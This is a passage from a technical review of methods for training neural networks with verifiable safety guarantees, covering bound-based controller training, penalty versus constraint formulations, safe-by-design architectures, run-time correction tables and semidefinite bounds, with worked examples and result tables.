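From any state where V is below ρ, V then shrinks by at least a fixed fraction κ at every step, so the system approaches the target. These states form the region of attraction. A larger κ means faster convergence.

Training could satisfy this rule trivially by raising V above ρ almost everywhere, so Shi and colleagues add a loss term that applies when too few randomly sampled states have V below ρ.

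Their method, CT-BaB, differs from ART in several ways. It starts with tens of thousands of parts in most cases and, after each pass, splits every part that still lacks a proof. For each split, it tries a cut along each input and keeps the one with the lowest total loss for the two halves. The loss also includes the worst violation that a gradient search finds in each part, which quickly removes obvious counterexamples. Training doesn't have to bring the bound to zero, because the verifier α,β-CROWN finishes the proof afterwards, starting from the parts that training created.

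Shi and colleagues compared this with the best earlier controllers, which Yang and colleagues trained on counterexamples in 2024. The table gives the size of the region of attraction as a share of the box in the new specification, calculated from the published volumes.

| System | Inputs | Verification time, counterexamples | Verification time, CT-BaB | Region, counterexamples | Region, CT-BaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
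| Pendulum, large torque | 2 | 33 s | 1.8 s | 41% | 88% |
| Planar quadrotor, state known | 6 | 1.1 h | 49 s | 0.06% | 1% |
| Planar quadrotor, state estimated | 8 | 8.9 h | 0.8 h | 0.0007% | 0.1% |

Training on counterexamples also produced controllers that could be verified, but the bound-based controllers have much larger regions of attraction and take far less time to verify. The quadrotors' shares look tiny partly because a region's share of the volume shrinks quickly as the number of inputs grows. With eight inputs, a region that fills 0.1% of a box has the same volume as a box with sides about 43% as long.

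These proofs can take a lot of computation. For the quadrotor with an estimated state, training lasted two hours, increased the number of parts from 44,032 to about 20 million, and proved 94% of them. The verifier then went through 2.7 billion further parts to complete the proof. When it started without the parts from training, it had not finished after 12 hours.

### Bounds on a whole path

A controller that must reach a goal without hitting obstacles needs a specification that covers many steps. One way to check it is to compute a box that contains all possible states after the first step, then use that box as the input region for the second step, and so on. If no box touches an obstacle, no path from the starting region hits one at any of these steps.

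Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025), in *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, compute these boxes with CROWN in every training iteration. Their loss rewards boxes near the goal and penalises overlap with obstacles. It uses no labelled examples and no reward from a simulator. (The weights printed for the first experiment have the wrong signs for this, which is probably a misprint because the trained controller does avoid the obstacles.)

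In that experiment, a simple vehicle drives past two obstacles to a goal. With a linear controller, all sampled paths avoid the obstacles, but the computed boxes overlap one of them, so safety is not proven. With a small neural network, the vehicle reaches the goal in 24 steps and the boxes avoid both obstacles. Chaudhury and colleagues also trained a network for a quadrotor model with six state variables, and none of its boxes touches an obstacle over 20 steps.

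These proofs cover the positions at each step but not the movement in between. The quadrotor's steps are 0.4 seconds apart and the smaller obstacle has a radius of only 0.3, so a fast enough quadrotor could in principle pass through part of it between two steps.

Another term in the loss penalises the volume of the boxes. When Chaudhury and colleagues raised its weight from 0.05 to 4, the vehicle behaved almost the same and its true set of reachable states hardly changed, but the computed boxes became much smaller. Training can therefore make a network easier to verify with little change in what it does. This is useful for checks during operation, which may have to use a fast and fairly loose method.

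A further term encourages the boxes to stop moving near the end of the path. In one experiment, the box after step 23 lay inside the box after step 22, which proves that the vehicle never leaves the earlier box from then on. That box is about 5.5 units long and the goal region has sides of only 1, so the vehicle may still end up well outside the goal.

For a standard oscillator problem, training took 45 seconds, compared with 188 seconds for an earlier method that estimated the gradient numerically. Chaudhury and colleagues point out that a penalty is only a soft requirement, so training may end with a controller that doesn't meet the specification.

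Other work adds the bound to an ordinary task loss. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) trains a controller to imitate an existing one, while a second loss term penalises a bound on a safety score for the states the new controller can reach. It uses a bound because the exact score usually takes too long to compute, and the tools that can compute it provide no gradient.

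For some small problems, researchers can avoid loose bounds. The method in *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis* (Chung and Kousik, 2025) computes the exact set of outputs of a ReLU network, even for input regions with holes or inward corners, and trains the network until this set avoids the unsafe region. The gradient then reflects only outputs that the network can produce. However, the method has to solve optimisation problems with binary variables, which can take exponential time. For networks with one hidden layer, *Learning Neural Networks under Input-Output Specifications* (Abdeen, Yin and colleagues, 2022) instead enforces a semidefinite condition during training.

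The most recent of these methods handles much larger systems. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) runs the computation in parallel on graphics processors and applies it to systems with up to 72 dimensions, including a robot that pushes a T-shaped object. For continuous-time systems, the bounds also cover the movement between control steps. Training penalises the size of the computed sets, and a planner then uses the sets to choose actions.

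The 72 dimensions are not directly comparable with Shi and colleagues' eight inputs because the input regions differ. Shen and Chou start from a small box around the robot's current estimated state and compute a new bound each time the robot replans. A specification for the whole operating range has to cover every state in advance.

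## A weighted penalty, a constraint or a guarantee by design

Search and sound bounds each produce a number that training multiplies by λ and adds to the task loss. Researchers disagree about using this weighted sum, because a better fit to the data can offset a violation. Some prefer to state the specification as a constraint that training has to meet. Others build the network so that it can't violate the specification, whatever its weights.

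### A penalty on a single parameter

Suppose a model has only one parameter, θ, and the problem is to

minimise (θ − 1)² subject to θ ≤ 0.

The task loss alone would put θ at 1. The best permitted value is 0, where the task loss is 1.

A squared penalty turns the problem into minimising (θ − 1)² + λ · max(0, θ)². For positive θ, the slope of this objective is 2(θ − 1) + 2λθ, which is zero at θ = 1/(1 + λ). Raising λ brings θ closer to zero, but θ still violates the constraint at any finite λ.

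With the hinge, the objective is (θ − 1)² + λ · max(0, θ). Its slope for positive θ is 2(θ − 1) + λ, so the minimum is at θ = 1 − λ/2 when λ is below 2, and at exactly 0 when λ is 2 or more. The table also includes the plain difference penalty, λθ.

| λ | θ with squared penalty | θ with hinge | θ with plain difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0 | −1 |
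| 99 | 0.01 | 0 | −48.5 |

The slopes at the boundary explain the results. At θ = 0, the task loss falls at a rate of 2 as θ rises. The hinge rises at a rate of λ from the boundary onwards, so any λ of at least 2 keeps θ at 0. The squared penalty is flat at the boundary, so it can't balance the task loss there. With a margin added, making the penalty max(0, θ + 0.1)², θ reaches 0 at λ = 10. The plain difference gives the right answer only at λ = 2 and pushes θ too far below 0 at any higher weight.

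A very large weight on the hinge makes gradient descent overshoot the boundary. With λ = 100 and a step size of 0.01, a step from θ = 0.01 lands at −0.97, and descending the task loss then takes 34 steps to bring θ back to the boundary.

These formulas hold because the objective is convex, which the loss of a neural network usually isn't. *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives a non-convex example: minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ ε. With ε = 0.5, the solution is x = π/6, but no weight c makes this the minimum of the weighted sum cos x + c · sin x. For c below 1, the minimum is at π/2, which violates the constraint. For c above 1, it is at 0, which meets the constraint but makes cos x larger than necessary.

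The hinge penalty, c · max(0, sin x − 0.5), does somewhat better here. It makes the correct solution, π/6, the overall minimum once c exceeds about 1.73. But gradient descent may not reach π/6, because the objective also falls towards π/2 from any point where tan x is greater than c. Even at c = 10, a run that starts at x = 1.5 ends at π/2 with a violation of 0.5.

### Setting the weight

Ramirez and colleagues accept fixed weights for preferences but not for requirements. They argue that a suitable weight may not exist, that finding one takes repeated training runs, and that using a weighted sum makes it hard to see how much violation the engineer has accepted. For example, a language model that must never give unsafe answers might give a few in return for being slightly more helpful, and lowering the safety penalty's weight would look like ordinary tuning.

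They exempt classical methods that penalise only violations, including specification penalties with a hinge. Their criticism does apply to losses without a cut-off, such as those of quantitative linear logic. Hidden violations are also less of a concern here, because a safety specification sets the allowed violation at zero and a verifier can check the trained network against it.

Tuning the weight is laborious when the result has to hit a target exactly. Ramirez and colleagues trained a digit classifier that could keep at most half of its connections active. They needed seven full training runs to find a fixed weight that came within one percentage point of the limit. In another test, a linear classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. Of 20 fixed weights, the 14 smallest left the average at 54% or less and the six largest pushed it to about 75% or more. A hinge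 needs less precise tuning because any weight above the threshold works in the convex case, but an engineer still doesn't know the threshold in advance.

A schedule changes the weight λ during training. The weight can start low, so that the network learns the task first, and then rise. With the squared penalty, raising λ shrinks the violation towards zero, but gradient descent then needs smaller steps. In the one-parameter example, it is stable only for step sizes below 1/(1 + λ), or 0.001 at λ = 999. Kheterpal and Jeannin, in *Towards a study of performance for safe neural network training*, mention a schedule from certified training that gradually shifts the balance between the ordinary loss and the robust loss.

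GradNorm, the method that Flinkow and colleagues chose for their 2025 framework, sets the weights automatically. Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues (2017), in *GradNorm*, designed it for networks that learn several tasks at once. For each loss, it measures the size of the weighted gradient, usually at the last layer that the tasks share. It then compares this size with the target

(average gradient size) · rᵅ,

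where r is the fraction of its starting value that the loss still has, divided by the average of these fractions over all losses. The setting α controls how strongly the method favours slow learners. GradNorm adjusts the weights to bring each gradient closer to its target, then rescales them so that their sum stays constant.

On photographs of indoor rooms, GradNorm lowered the error on all three tasks compared with equal weights, and training took about 5% longer. But GradNorm balances learning speeds and doesn't enforce a constraint. Suppose the task loss has fallen to 50% of its starting value and the specification penalty to 10%. With α = 1, the target for the penalty's gradient is one fifth of the target for the task's gradient, although the network still breaks the specification. With α = 0, both gradients have the same target size. In the one-parameter example they point in opposite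 directions, so they would cancel and θ would stop at some value between 0 and 1. Gradients in a real network rarely oppose each other so exactly, but GradNorm still doesn't favour a solution with zero violation.

### Multipliers that respond to the violation

A Lagrange multiplier is a weight that rises while the network breaks the constraint. Let g(w) be the worst value of the inequality over the input region, positive when the network with weights w breaks it and negative when there is room to spare. After each update of w, training also updates the multiplier:

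λ ← max(0, λ + η · g(w)).

The step size η sets how fast λ reacts. At η = 0, the method reduces to a fixed weight.

In the one-parameter example, g is θ itself. Suppose η = 1 and θ moves to its best value after every update of λ. Then λ takes the values 0, 1, 1.5 and 1.75, approaching 2, while θ takes the values 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, approaching 0. The engineer doesn't need to know the threshold of 2 in advance, because the method finds it.

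In the test with the 70% target, Ramirez and colleagues tried the same 20 values as step sizes for the multiplier, and 15 of them met the target, with an accuracy of 84%. The fixed weight that came closest to the target had an accuracy of 74%. The comparison slightly disadvantages fixed weights, because the multiplier settled at 1.83, in a gap between two of the tested weights, and Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer search might find a good one. The multiplier added about 5% to the training time in this test and under 2% for the digit classifier. Both models are small, but the paper cites work that uses multipliers for image networks at ImageNet scale and for safety thresholds in language models.

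Such methods took time to spread. *Constrained Deep Networks* (2019) reports that most deep-learning researchers avoided multipliers because the extra updates might interfere with the speed and good generalisation of ordinary training. It also points out that penalties don't protect constraints the network already meets, so when several constraints compete, a step that repairs one can break another.

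Multipliers can also fail when the problem isn't convex. In the cosine example, the plain update oscillates or gets stuck at an end of the range. Ramirez and colleagues made it converge by adding a term that reacts to changes in the violation. This damps the oscillation but adds another setting to tune.

For a safety specification, the multiplier also depends on how accurately g is measured. If a search misses every violation, λ falls until the constraint no longer affects the weights. If a sound bound is loose, λ can keep growing on a network that is already safe. Ramirez and colleagues suggest that endless growth often means that no network can meet the constraint, but it may only mean that the bound is too loose to show that the network meets it. Tighter bounds reduce this risk, and *Training Safe Neural Networks with Global SDP Bounds* (Soletskyi and Dalrymple, 2024) combines a multiplier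 scheme with bounds from semidefinite programming.

### Safe Predictors

The argument for a guarantee by design is that safety shouldn't depend on how well training goes, as it does with penalties and multipliers. If the specification holds for every setting of the weights, it holds before training, after every update and for any random seed. Engineers can retrain the network on new data, even while it is in use, without a new proof, and they have no λ to choose. In the one-parameter example, they could write θ as −z² and train z. No value of z can then make θ positive, and ordinary gradient descent moves θ to 0.

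Mell, Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Predictors for Enforcing Input-Output Specifications*, apply this idea to networks. They contrast it with ART, which gives its guarantee only after successful training. Their method takes several specifications, each with an input region A_i and a set of permitted outputs B_i, and works as follows:

1. For every combination of regions that overlap, build a predictor whose outputs always satisfy all the conditions that apply there. Build one more, without restrictions, for inputs outside all regions.
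2. For each region, define a proximity function that is 0 inside the region and rises towards 1 with distance from it.
3. Give each predictor a weight. Multiply the proximity values of the regions it ignores by (1 − proximity) for each region it respects.
4. Output the weighted average of all the predictions.

Suppose there are two regions, and an input lies in A_1 but outside A_2, with a proximity value of 0.6 for A_2. The predictors that ignore A_1 get a weight of zero, the one that respects only A_1 gets 0.6, and the one that respects both regions gets 0.4. If the last two predict 3 and 5 respectively, the output is 3.8. Both predictions lie in B_1, so their weighted average does too if B_1 is convex, meaning it contains every point on the line segment between any two of its members.

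Many safety conditions aren't convex. Property 2 of ACAS Xu, for example, says that "clear of conflict" must not have the highest score. Suppose one predictor scores "clear of conflict" 10, weak left 11 and the other advisories 0, and a second predictor does the same but with weak left and weak right swapped. Both outputs satisfy the property, but their average gives "clear of conflict" 10 and each weak turn 5.5, which violates it. An engineer can replace the condition with a stricter convex one, but the stricter condition also forbids some safe outputs.

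Mell and colleagues did this for VerticalCAS, a simplified collision-avoidance system that advises climbs and descents. The specification forbids any advisory after which no later advisory could prevent a near-collision. They tested two networks:

| Previous advisory | Accuracy, ordinary network | Accuracy, safe predictor | Violations, ordinary network | Violations, safe predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
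| Clear of conflict | 96.87% | 96.69% | 0.22% | 0% |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min | 93.89% | 94.78% | 0.20% | 0% |

The guarantee costs almost no accuracy here, though the ordinary networks rarely broke the specification in the first place.

Large regions and many inputs add little difficulty, because the method never has to bound the network's outputs over a region. For a box-shaped region, it only has to compare each input with that input's limits. The number of regions matters more, because each combination of regions needs its own predictor. With c regions there can be up to 2ᶜ combinations, or 1,024 for ten regions that all overlap, although engineers can leave out those that never occur. Outside the regions, every predictor has some weight, so the system has to run them all, but they can share their early layers to limit the extra computation.

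The construction also exposes contradictions. If two specifications apply to some of the same inputs but have no permitted output in common, the engineer cannot build the predictor for those inputs and learns this before training. If the specifications were enforced with a penalty instead, the penalty would stay above zero.

### A simpler proof for the last layer

*SMLE* (Francobaldi and Lombardi, 2025) changes the network so that a verifier only has to analyze a small part of it. Most networks end in a linear layer that turns the values of the last hidden layer into outputs. SMLE clips those hidden values to lower and upper limits that two much simpler models compute from the input. The last layer then only receives values within these limits, so the verifier can ignore everything before the clipping except the two simple models.

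After each ordinary training step, the program looks for a counterexample within the limits and makes the smallest change to the last layer that removes it. When training ends, it repeats this correction until it finds no more counterexamples or reaches an iteration limit. The specification is guaranteed only once this final search finds no more counterexamples, so SMLE lacks the protection that Safe Predictors offer before and during training. In the experiments, the final correction succeeded for every model.

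The method handles input regions and output conditions given by linear inequalities joined by "and". Francobaldi and Lombardi also adapted it to classifiers that may assign several labels but must never assign certain pairs together. With linear regions and conditions, checking the specification takes time polynomial in the number of inputs and the size of the last hidden layer, but the search for strong counterexamples uses binary variables and can take much longer in the worst case.

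An alternative to SMLE is a correction at run time, which replaces each forbidden prediction with the nearest permitted one. For the forbidden pairs, this correction has to solve an NP-hard problem for every input and was up to 2¹³ (about 8,000) times slower than an ordinary network. SMLE was only about twice as slow, with slightly lower accuracy in most tests. Training an ordinary network on corrected labels added no computation at run time, but in the worst cases the network broke the specification on more than half of the test inputs.

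If the limits are the same for every input, the last layer receives the same range of values everywhere, so an output condition meant for one region restricts the whole network. This made little difference in the synthetic tests, where R² (a measure of fit, with 1 being perfect) was 0.814 with constant limits and 0.819 with limits that varied with the input. It could matter far more for a rare situation such as the one in property 2.

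### Staying safe at every training step

An ordinary network could also keep its guarantee during training if a verifier approved every update. Kheterpal and Jeannin propose to study how this affects the final network by comparing three strategies on the ACAS Xu specifications. A penalty discourages unsafe outputs without forbidding them. An exploration budget allows unsafe weights for a set number of steps, after which training returns to the last safe weights if there is any violation. The strictest strategy adjusts the final layer until every output is safe, using the sets of values that a verifier computes.

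They worry that safe training might get stuck. Gradient descent can pass through poor weights on its way to good ones, and a rule that forbids every unsafe step may block that path. The proposal has no results yet, so the size of this effect is unknown. The finished network would run as fast as any other of its size, because all the extra computation happens during training. That computation grows with the number of inputs. Repairing only the last layer is manageable because it is a linear program, whereas repairing all layers at once is NP-complete.

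A proof can also cover the training code instead of the network. In *Constrained Training of Neural Networks via Theorem Proving*, Chevallier, Whyte and colleagues (2022) found that the program behind an earlier paper on robot movement didn't match the paper's formulas and left out one logical operator. They defined a loss for requirements over time in the proof assistant Isabelle, proved that the loss and its gradient are correct, and generated the training code from the proof. This rules out some programming errors in the penalty, but the trained network can still break the requirements.

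### Safety Nets and corrections at run time

A shield is a separate program that intercepts unsafe actions while the system runs. It doesn't have to analyse the network, so it can protect models that are far too large for current verifiers. But according to *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026), the interventions disrupt the model's learned behaviour, and the check adds computation at every step.

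In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) avoid most of that computation by finding the errors in advance. A Safety Net starts from a lookup table with the correct advice at every point of a grid. Engineers train a network to reproduce the table, run it on every grid point and store each error with its correction. In operation, the system rounds the input to the nearest grid point and looks for that point among the stored errors. If the point is there, the system gives the stored correction; otherwise, the network gives the advice.

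Christensen and colleagues built Safety Nets for two simplified open-source systems, HCAS for turns and VCAS for climbs and descents:

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Grid points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for the corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
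| Time per advisory on an ordinary processor | 20 µs | 46 µs |

The real system updates its advice about once per second, so speed isn't an obstacle. The output condition can take any form, because the stored correction can be any value, including one from a non-convex set. The guarantee holds even for a badly trained network, though such a network needs a larger correction table.

Christensen and colleagues compare the Safety Nets' memory use with the at least 4 GiB needed for a full lookup table, but that table covers far more situations. The simplified systems need only one advisory per grid point, so a plain array with one byte per point would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, less than the corresponding Safety Net in each case. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format for the corrections would reduce the VCAS Safety Net to 20 MiB, which would make it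 smaller than the array. So far the experiment is stronger evidence for the guarantee than for the memory saving.

The guarantee also covers only the grid. HCAS has 41 values for each angle. If they are evenly spaced, neighbouring values are 9 degrees apart, and rounding can change an angle by up to 4.5 degrees. An earlier version of Safety Nets used verifiers to check whole boxes between grid points. This covers the continuous region, but only for fixed speeds and a single time to closest approach. Both versions match the lookup table, so they repeat any unsafe advice it contains.

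Every additional input multiplies the size of the grid. Each HCAS network has three inputs and a grid of 53,792 points. Adding an input with 40 possible values would increase the grid to more than two million points, and adding two such inputs would increase it to 86 million. For the full range of situations in ACAS Xu, Christensen and colleagues estimate about 1.2 billion points per network. An exhaustive check is therefore practical for controllers with a handful of inputs but impossible for images.

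Engineers can combine a penalty with any of these designs. Flinkow and colleagues point out that a logical loss can complement any architecture. If a shield or a correction table guarantees safety, the penalty only has to make violations rare, so that the shield intervenes less often and the table stays small.

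## Whether proven bounds can guide training over large input regions

Shi and colleagues trained controllers using a proven bound over a whole operating range, but with eight inputs the final proof had to be divided into 2.7 billion parts. They describe the bound as extremely loose when computed for the whole range at once. Many systems have far more than eight inputs, and a penalty based on a bound can work for them only if the bound stays fairly tight as the region and the number of inputs grow.

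### Why bounds loosen as the region grows

A ReLU neuron is linear as long as its input stays on one side of zero, and linear bound propagation is exact for linear functions. In a small region around one example, most neurons' inputs stay on one side, so the bound is fairly tight. Over a whole operating region, most inputs cross zero. If a neuron's input runs from −u to u, the line that bounds its output from above is (x + u)/2, which is too high by u/2 at zero. A larger region therefore makes more inputs cross zero and loosens the bound for each neuron whose input does.

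A sum of n ReLU neurons shows how much this can cost. Take

f(x) = relu(x₁) + … + relu(xₙ), for all x with x₁² + … + xₙ² ≤ 1.

The region is a ball of radius 1. The true maximum is √n, which f reaches when every input equals 1/√n. Each input can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, so linear bound propagation gives

f(x) ≤ n/2 + (x₁ + … + xₙ)/2 ≤ n/2 + √n/2.

The bound is 1.71 for two inputs and 23.2 for 40, while the true maximums are 1.41 and 6.3. The method gives every neuron its own slack, although the ball limits the neurons jointly. For example, if one input is 1, all the others are zero.

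Splitting the region removes the slack slowly. A cut at x₁ = 0 makes the first neuron linear in both halves and leaves the other 39 unchanged. To bring the bound for 40 inputs down to 10, every part needs at least 24 such cuts, which produces at least 2²⁴ parts, or almost 17 million. Cutting every input at zero produces 2⁴⁰ parts, about 1.1 trillion. Splitting only the hard parts saves little here because all the parts are hard.

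### Semidefinite bounds

A semidefinite program is an optimisation problem over matrices. It can record how neurons depend on each other, because its matrix has an entry for every pair of them. Soletskyi and Dalrymple use such a program, which Raghunathan and colleagues introduced for robustness in 2018. It starts from an exact description of the ReLU. The value z equals relu(x) if and only if

z ≥ 0, z ≥ x and z(z − x) = 0.

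For x = 2, the last condition leaves z = 0 or z = 2, and z ≥ x rules out 0. For x = −1, it leaves z = 0 or z = −1, and z ≥ 0 rules out −1.

The last condition contains the products z² and zx. To make it linear, the method puts the number 1, all the inputs and all the neuron values in a vector v, and forms a matrix P with the product of every pair of entries. The condition then becomes a linear equation in which the entry of P for z² equals the entry for zx. The ball constraint also becomes linear, since it requires the entries for the squared inputs to add up to at most ε², where ε is the radius.

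The requirement that P contain the pairwise products of a single vector's entries still makes the problem NP-hard. The semidefinite program replaces this requirement with a weaker one, that P be positive semidefinite, which means that qᵀPq is never negative for any vector q. Every true product matrix meets the weaker requirement, because qᵀPq is then the square of a number. Some other matrices meet it too, so the maximum over all of them may exceed the network's true maximum but can't fall below it. The bound is therefore sound, and a computer can find it in polynomial time.

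For the sum of ReLU neurons, this bound is exactly √n. With zᵢ for relu(xᵢ), the following identity holds for any positive number t:

t + n/(4t) − f(x) = t·(1 − Σxᵢ²) + t·Σ(xᵢ − zᵢ)² + t·Σ(zᵢ − 1/(2t))².

It uses only the condition zᵢ² = zᵢxᵢ. Every term on the right is nonnegative inside the ball, so f(x) is at most t + n/(4t) for any t. For 40 inputs, the bound is 11 at t = 1 and 6.3 at the best choice, t = 3.16.

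The number t plays the part of a dual solution. In general, write the program as: maximise ⟨C, P⟩ + c subject to A(P) = a, with P positive semidefinite. Here ⟨C, P⟩ multiplies the matching entries of two matrices and adds up the results, and A(P) = a collects the linear conditions. A dual solution y gives each condition a weight. If the matrix S = Aᵀ(y) − C is positive semidefinite, then

⟨C, P⟩ = aᵀy − ⟨S, P⟩ ≤ aᵀy,

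because ⟨S, P⟩ is never negative for two positive semidefinite matrices. So aᵀy + c is a valid bound for every such y, including a poor one. This is useful in training, where there is no time to solve the program fully after each change to the weights. An unfinished search for the best P would be useless as a proof, since its value could lie below the true worst case.

### How fast the bounds grow with the number of inputs

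Soletskyi and Dalrymple prove growth rates for wide networks with random weights, where the number of inputs d and the number of neurons per layer h increase in a fixed ratio:

| Region | Linear bounds | Semidefinite bound |
|---|---|---|
| Ball of radius ε | At least proportional to εd | At most proportional to 1 + ε |
| Box from −ε to ε in every input | At least proportional to εd | At most proportional to ε√d |

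The semidefinite rates follow from the length of the vector of neuron values. The program's conditions imply that each layer multiplies this length by at most the norm of its weight matrix, apart from a contribution from the biases. In wide random networks these norms are close to constants, so the rates depend only on the length of the input, which is at most ε in the ball and reaches ε√d at a corner of the box.

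The theorem on linear bounds covers networks with one hidden layer and no biases. With d inputs and h hidden neurons, each hidden neuron's input then ranges over about ±ε√d/2. Adding up the slack, weighted by the output layer, shows that the linear bound is at least ε√(dh)/16. When h = 3d, this is about 0.11εd, and the same proofs show that the semidefinite bound is at most 0.91ε for the ball and 0.91ε√d for the box. For the ball with 40 inputs and ε = 1, the linear bound is therefore at least 4.3 and the semidefinite bound at most 0.91. For the box, the two formulas are equal at about 71 inputs, and with fewer inputs the theorems don't establish which bound is tighter.

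The linear theorem is too pessimistic for the ball because its proof puts a box around the ball before computing the limits of the hidden neurons. A program that uses the ball itself gets limits of about ±0.58ε instead of ±0.5ε√d, and the slack then grows with √d. The semidefinite bound is still tighter by a factor that grows with √d. For the box, no sound bound can grow more slowly than √d, because the true maximum of a random network grows at that rate.

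Soletskyi and Dalrymple also measured the gap between each bound and the highest output that a gradient search found. In almost all cases, the gap for α-CROWN, a linear method, was about ten times the semidefinite gap. On the ball, the semidefinite gap hardly grew with the number of inputs. Both gaps were much wider for trained networks than for random ones, which is a reason for caution about the theorems, since a penalty is applied to networks during training.

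They then used several verifiers, including Marabou and α,β-CROWN, to try to prove a bound as good as the semidefinite one for random networks over a box. All of the verifiers began to have difficulty at around 10 inputs and 20 neurons per layer, even though they could split the problem into smaller ones.

Larger networks show the same weakness when the input region is a ball. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the slope of each linear bound and uses semidefinite reasoning to tighten its constant term. For the sum of n ReLU neurons, the constant falls from n/2 to √n/2, which makes the bound exact. The method adds one parameter per layer, whereas an ordinary semidefinite program needs n² for a layer of n neurons. The ordinary program's running time also grows roughly with n³.

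On an image classifier with 2.47 million parameters, α-CROWN proved robustness to small Euclidean perturbations for 2.5% of images, and the best method with splitting and extra constraints proved it for 6%. Multiplying the norms of the layers proved it for 47.5%, and SDP-CROWN for 63.5%. These regions are small balls around images, so linear bounds can fail because of a region's shape as well as its size. Chiu and colleagues present SDP-CROWN as a verifier, but its bound is differentiable almost everywhere, so training could in principle penalise it.

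### Training on two concentric spheres

Soletskyi and Dalrymple tested semidefinite bounds in training on a synthetic problem that Gilmer and colleagues published in 2018. Half the data points lie on a sphere of radius 1 and half on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. The network f should give a negative output for the inner sphere and a positive one for the outer sphere. The safety specification says that no point in the inner ball may count as outer:

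for all x with ‖x‖ ≤ 1: f(x) ≤ 0.

Ordinary training can reach a perfect score on the data and still leave many points in the ball with a positive output. When a classifier was both perfect on the data and safe, its weights were so large that no bound could prove it safe without splitting on every neuron. Training therefore has to find a network that is safe and easy to prove safe.

The method minimises the task loss under the constraint that the dual bound aᵀy + c is at most zero. It improves the bound and the weights in turn:

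1. With the weights fixed, compute the best y from a formula.
2. Update S, setting its negative eigenvalues to zero so that it stays positive semidefinite.
3. Update the Lagrange multipliers that penalise any mismatch between S and Aᵀ(y) − C.
4. Repeat these steps until the mismatch is below a tolerance δ.
5. Update the multiplier for the constraint that the bound is at most zero.
6. Take one gradient step on the weights, recompute the program for the new network and start again from the current y and S.

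The tolerance δ was the critical setting. If it is too large, the computed bound moves far from the true semidefinite bound and the finished network is unsafe, but if it is too small, the program works mostly on the matrices and hardly changes the weights. Some mismatch always remains, so the bound during training is only approximate. Soletskyi and Dalrymple recompute it with a standard solver at the end and use that result for the proof.

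All the networks in the table passed this final check, so they classify every point of the inner sphere correctly. They all have two hidden layers, each with three times as many neurons as the network has inputs.

| Inputs | Accuracy | Training time | Time for the semidefinite proof | Time for α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91.8% | 35 s | 0.4 s | 0.4 s |
| 7 | 95.3% | 19 s | 0.6 s | 14.3 s |
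| 8 | 93.4% | 22 s | 3 s | 106 s |
| 9 | 93.0% | 22 s | 2.4 s | 508 s |
| 10 | 96.9% | 48 s | 2.4 s | 7,484 s |
| 15 | 91.4% | 64 s | 13 s | Timeout |
| 20 | 93.0% | 206 s | 10.4 s | Timeout |
| 40 | 91.8% | 1,209 s | 163 s | Timeout |

Accuracy shows no downward trend as the number of inputs increases to 40, though these are the best results from a search over settings. All the errors are on the outer class. With 40 inputs, the network assigns about 16% of the outer points to the inner sphere.

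α,β-CROWN's running time grew roughly eightfold with each input added between 7 and 10. At that rate, 15 inputs would take about eight years. This estimate is rough because each row describes a single network. All the times come from one Apple M2 Pro chip, whereas α,β-CROWN is designed to run on graphics processors. Faster hardware would shorten the times but not change how they grow.

The comparison also favours the semidefinite method because training had already made its bound small on these networks, as the training of Shi and colleagues did for linear bounds. A fairer test would also train networks on linear bounds with splitting and measure how many inputs they can handle.

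### What makes the spheres an easy case

This task doesn't need a neural network, since a program can measure a point's distance from the centre and compare it with 1.15. The problem also suits the bound unusually well, because semidefinite conditions keep track of lengths and the length of the input decides the class. Even a much cruder bound could succeed. The function ‖x‖ − 1.15 separates the spheres and rises by at most 1 per unit of distance. It equals −1.15 at the centre, so its output in the inner ball can't exceed −0.15.

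The largest network has about 20,000 parameters, not many more than an ACAS Xu network. Its matrix P has at least 281 rows: one for the constant 1, 40 for the inputs and 240 for the neurons. The time for each pass grows with the cube of the matrix size, so this scheme would be impractical for a hidden layer with thousands of neurons.

The guarantee covers only the inner class, because the bound can't represent a hollow region. For any point inside the outer sphere, the program can raise the entries for its squared inputs until they add up to 1.3², because none of the conditions on the neurons uses those entries. A guarantee for the outer sphere would therefore also cover the whole ball inside it, including the inner class. Only a network that outputs zero everywhere in the inner ball could meet the guarantees for both classes.

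Splitting the outer sphere into pieces would avoid this in principle, but each piece would have to be small enough for its convex hull to miss the inner ball. With 40 inputs, such a piece covers at most about two billionths of the sphere, so covering the whole sphere would take hundreds of millions of pieces.

### Boxes and the search for tighter bounds

Most written specifications use boxes, and the method failed on boxes with only a few inputs. Soletskyi and Dalrymple repeated the experiment with the surfaces of two concentric boxes, one 1.3 times as large as the other. Giving the same answer every time would score 50%. Accuracy was 98.6% with two inputs, 88.1% with three, 82.5% with four and 61.7% with five, although training ran much longer than on the spheres.

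They suspect that the semidefinite bound is too loose on boxes to guide training. The shape of the classes may contribute. With five inputs, the corners of the inner box are 2.24 from the centre, while the nearest points of the outer box are only 1.3 away. The length of an input is therefore a poor indicator of its class, which makes a bound that mainly limits lengths less informative.

Linear bounds with splitting have handled boxes of this size. ART enforced the ACAS Xu properties over boxes with five inputs, and Shi and colleagues handled boxes with up to eight. The tasks differ too much to rank the methods, but the box experiment gives no reason to prefer semidefinite bounds for a specification with five inputs.

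The method looks more promising where the region is naturally round. In stability problems, for example, the region of attraction is an ellipsoid if the Lyapunov function is quadratic. Soletskyi and Dalrymple name jointly training controllers and Lyapunov functions as a next step.

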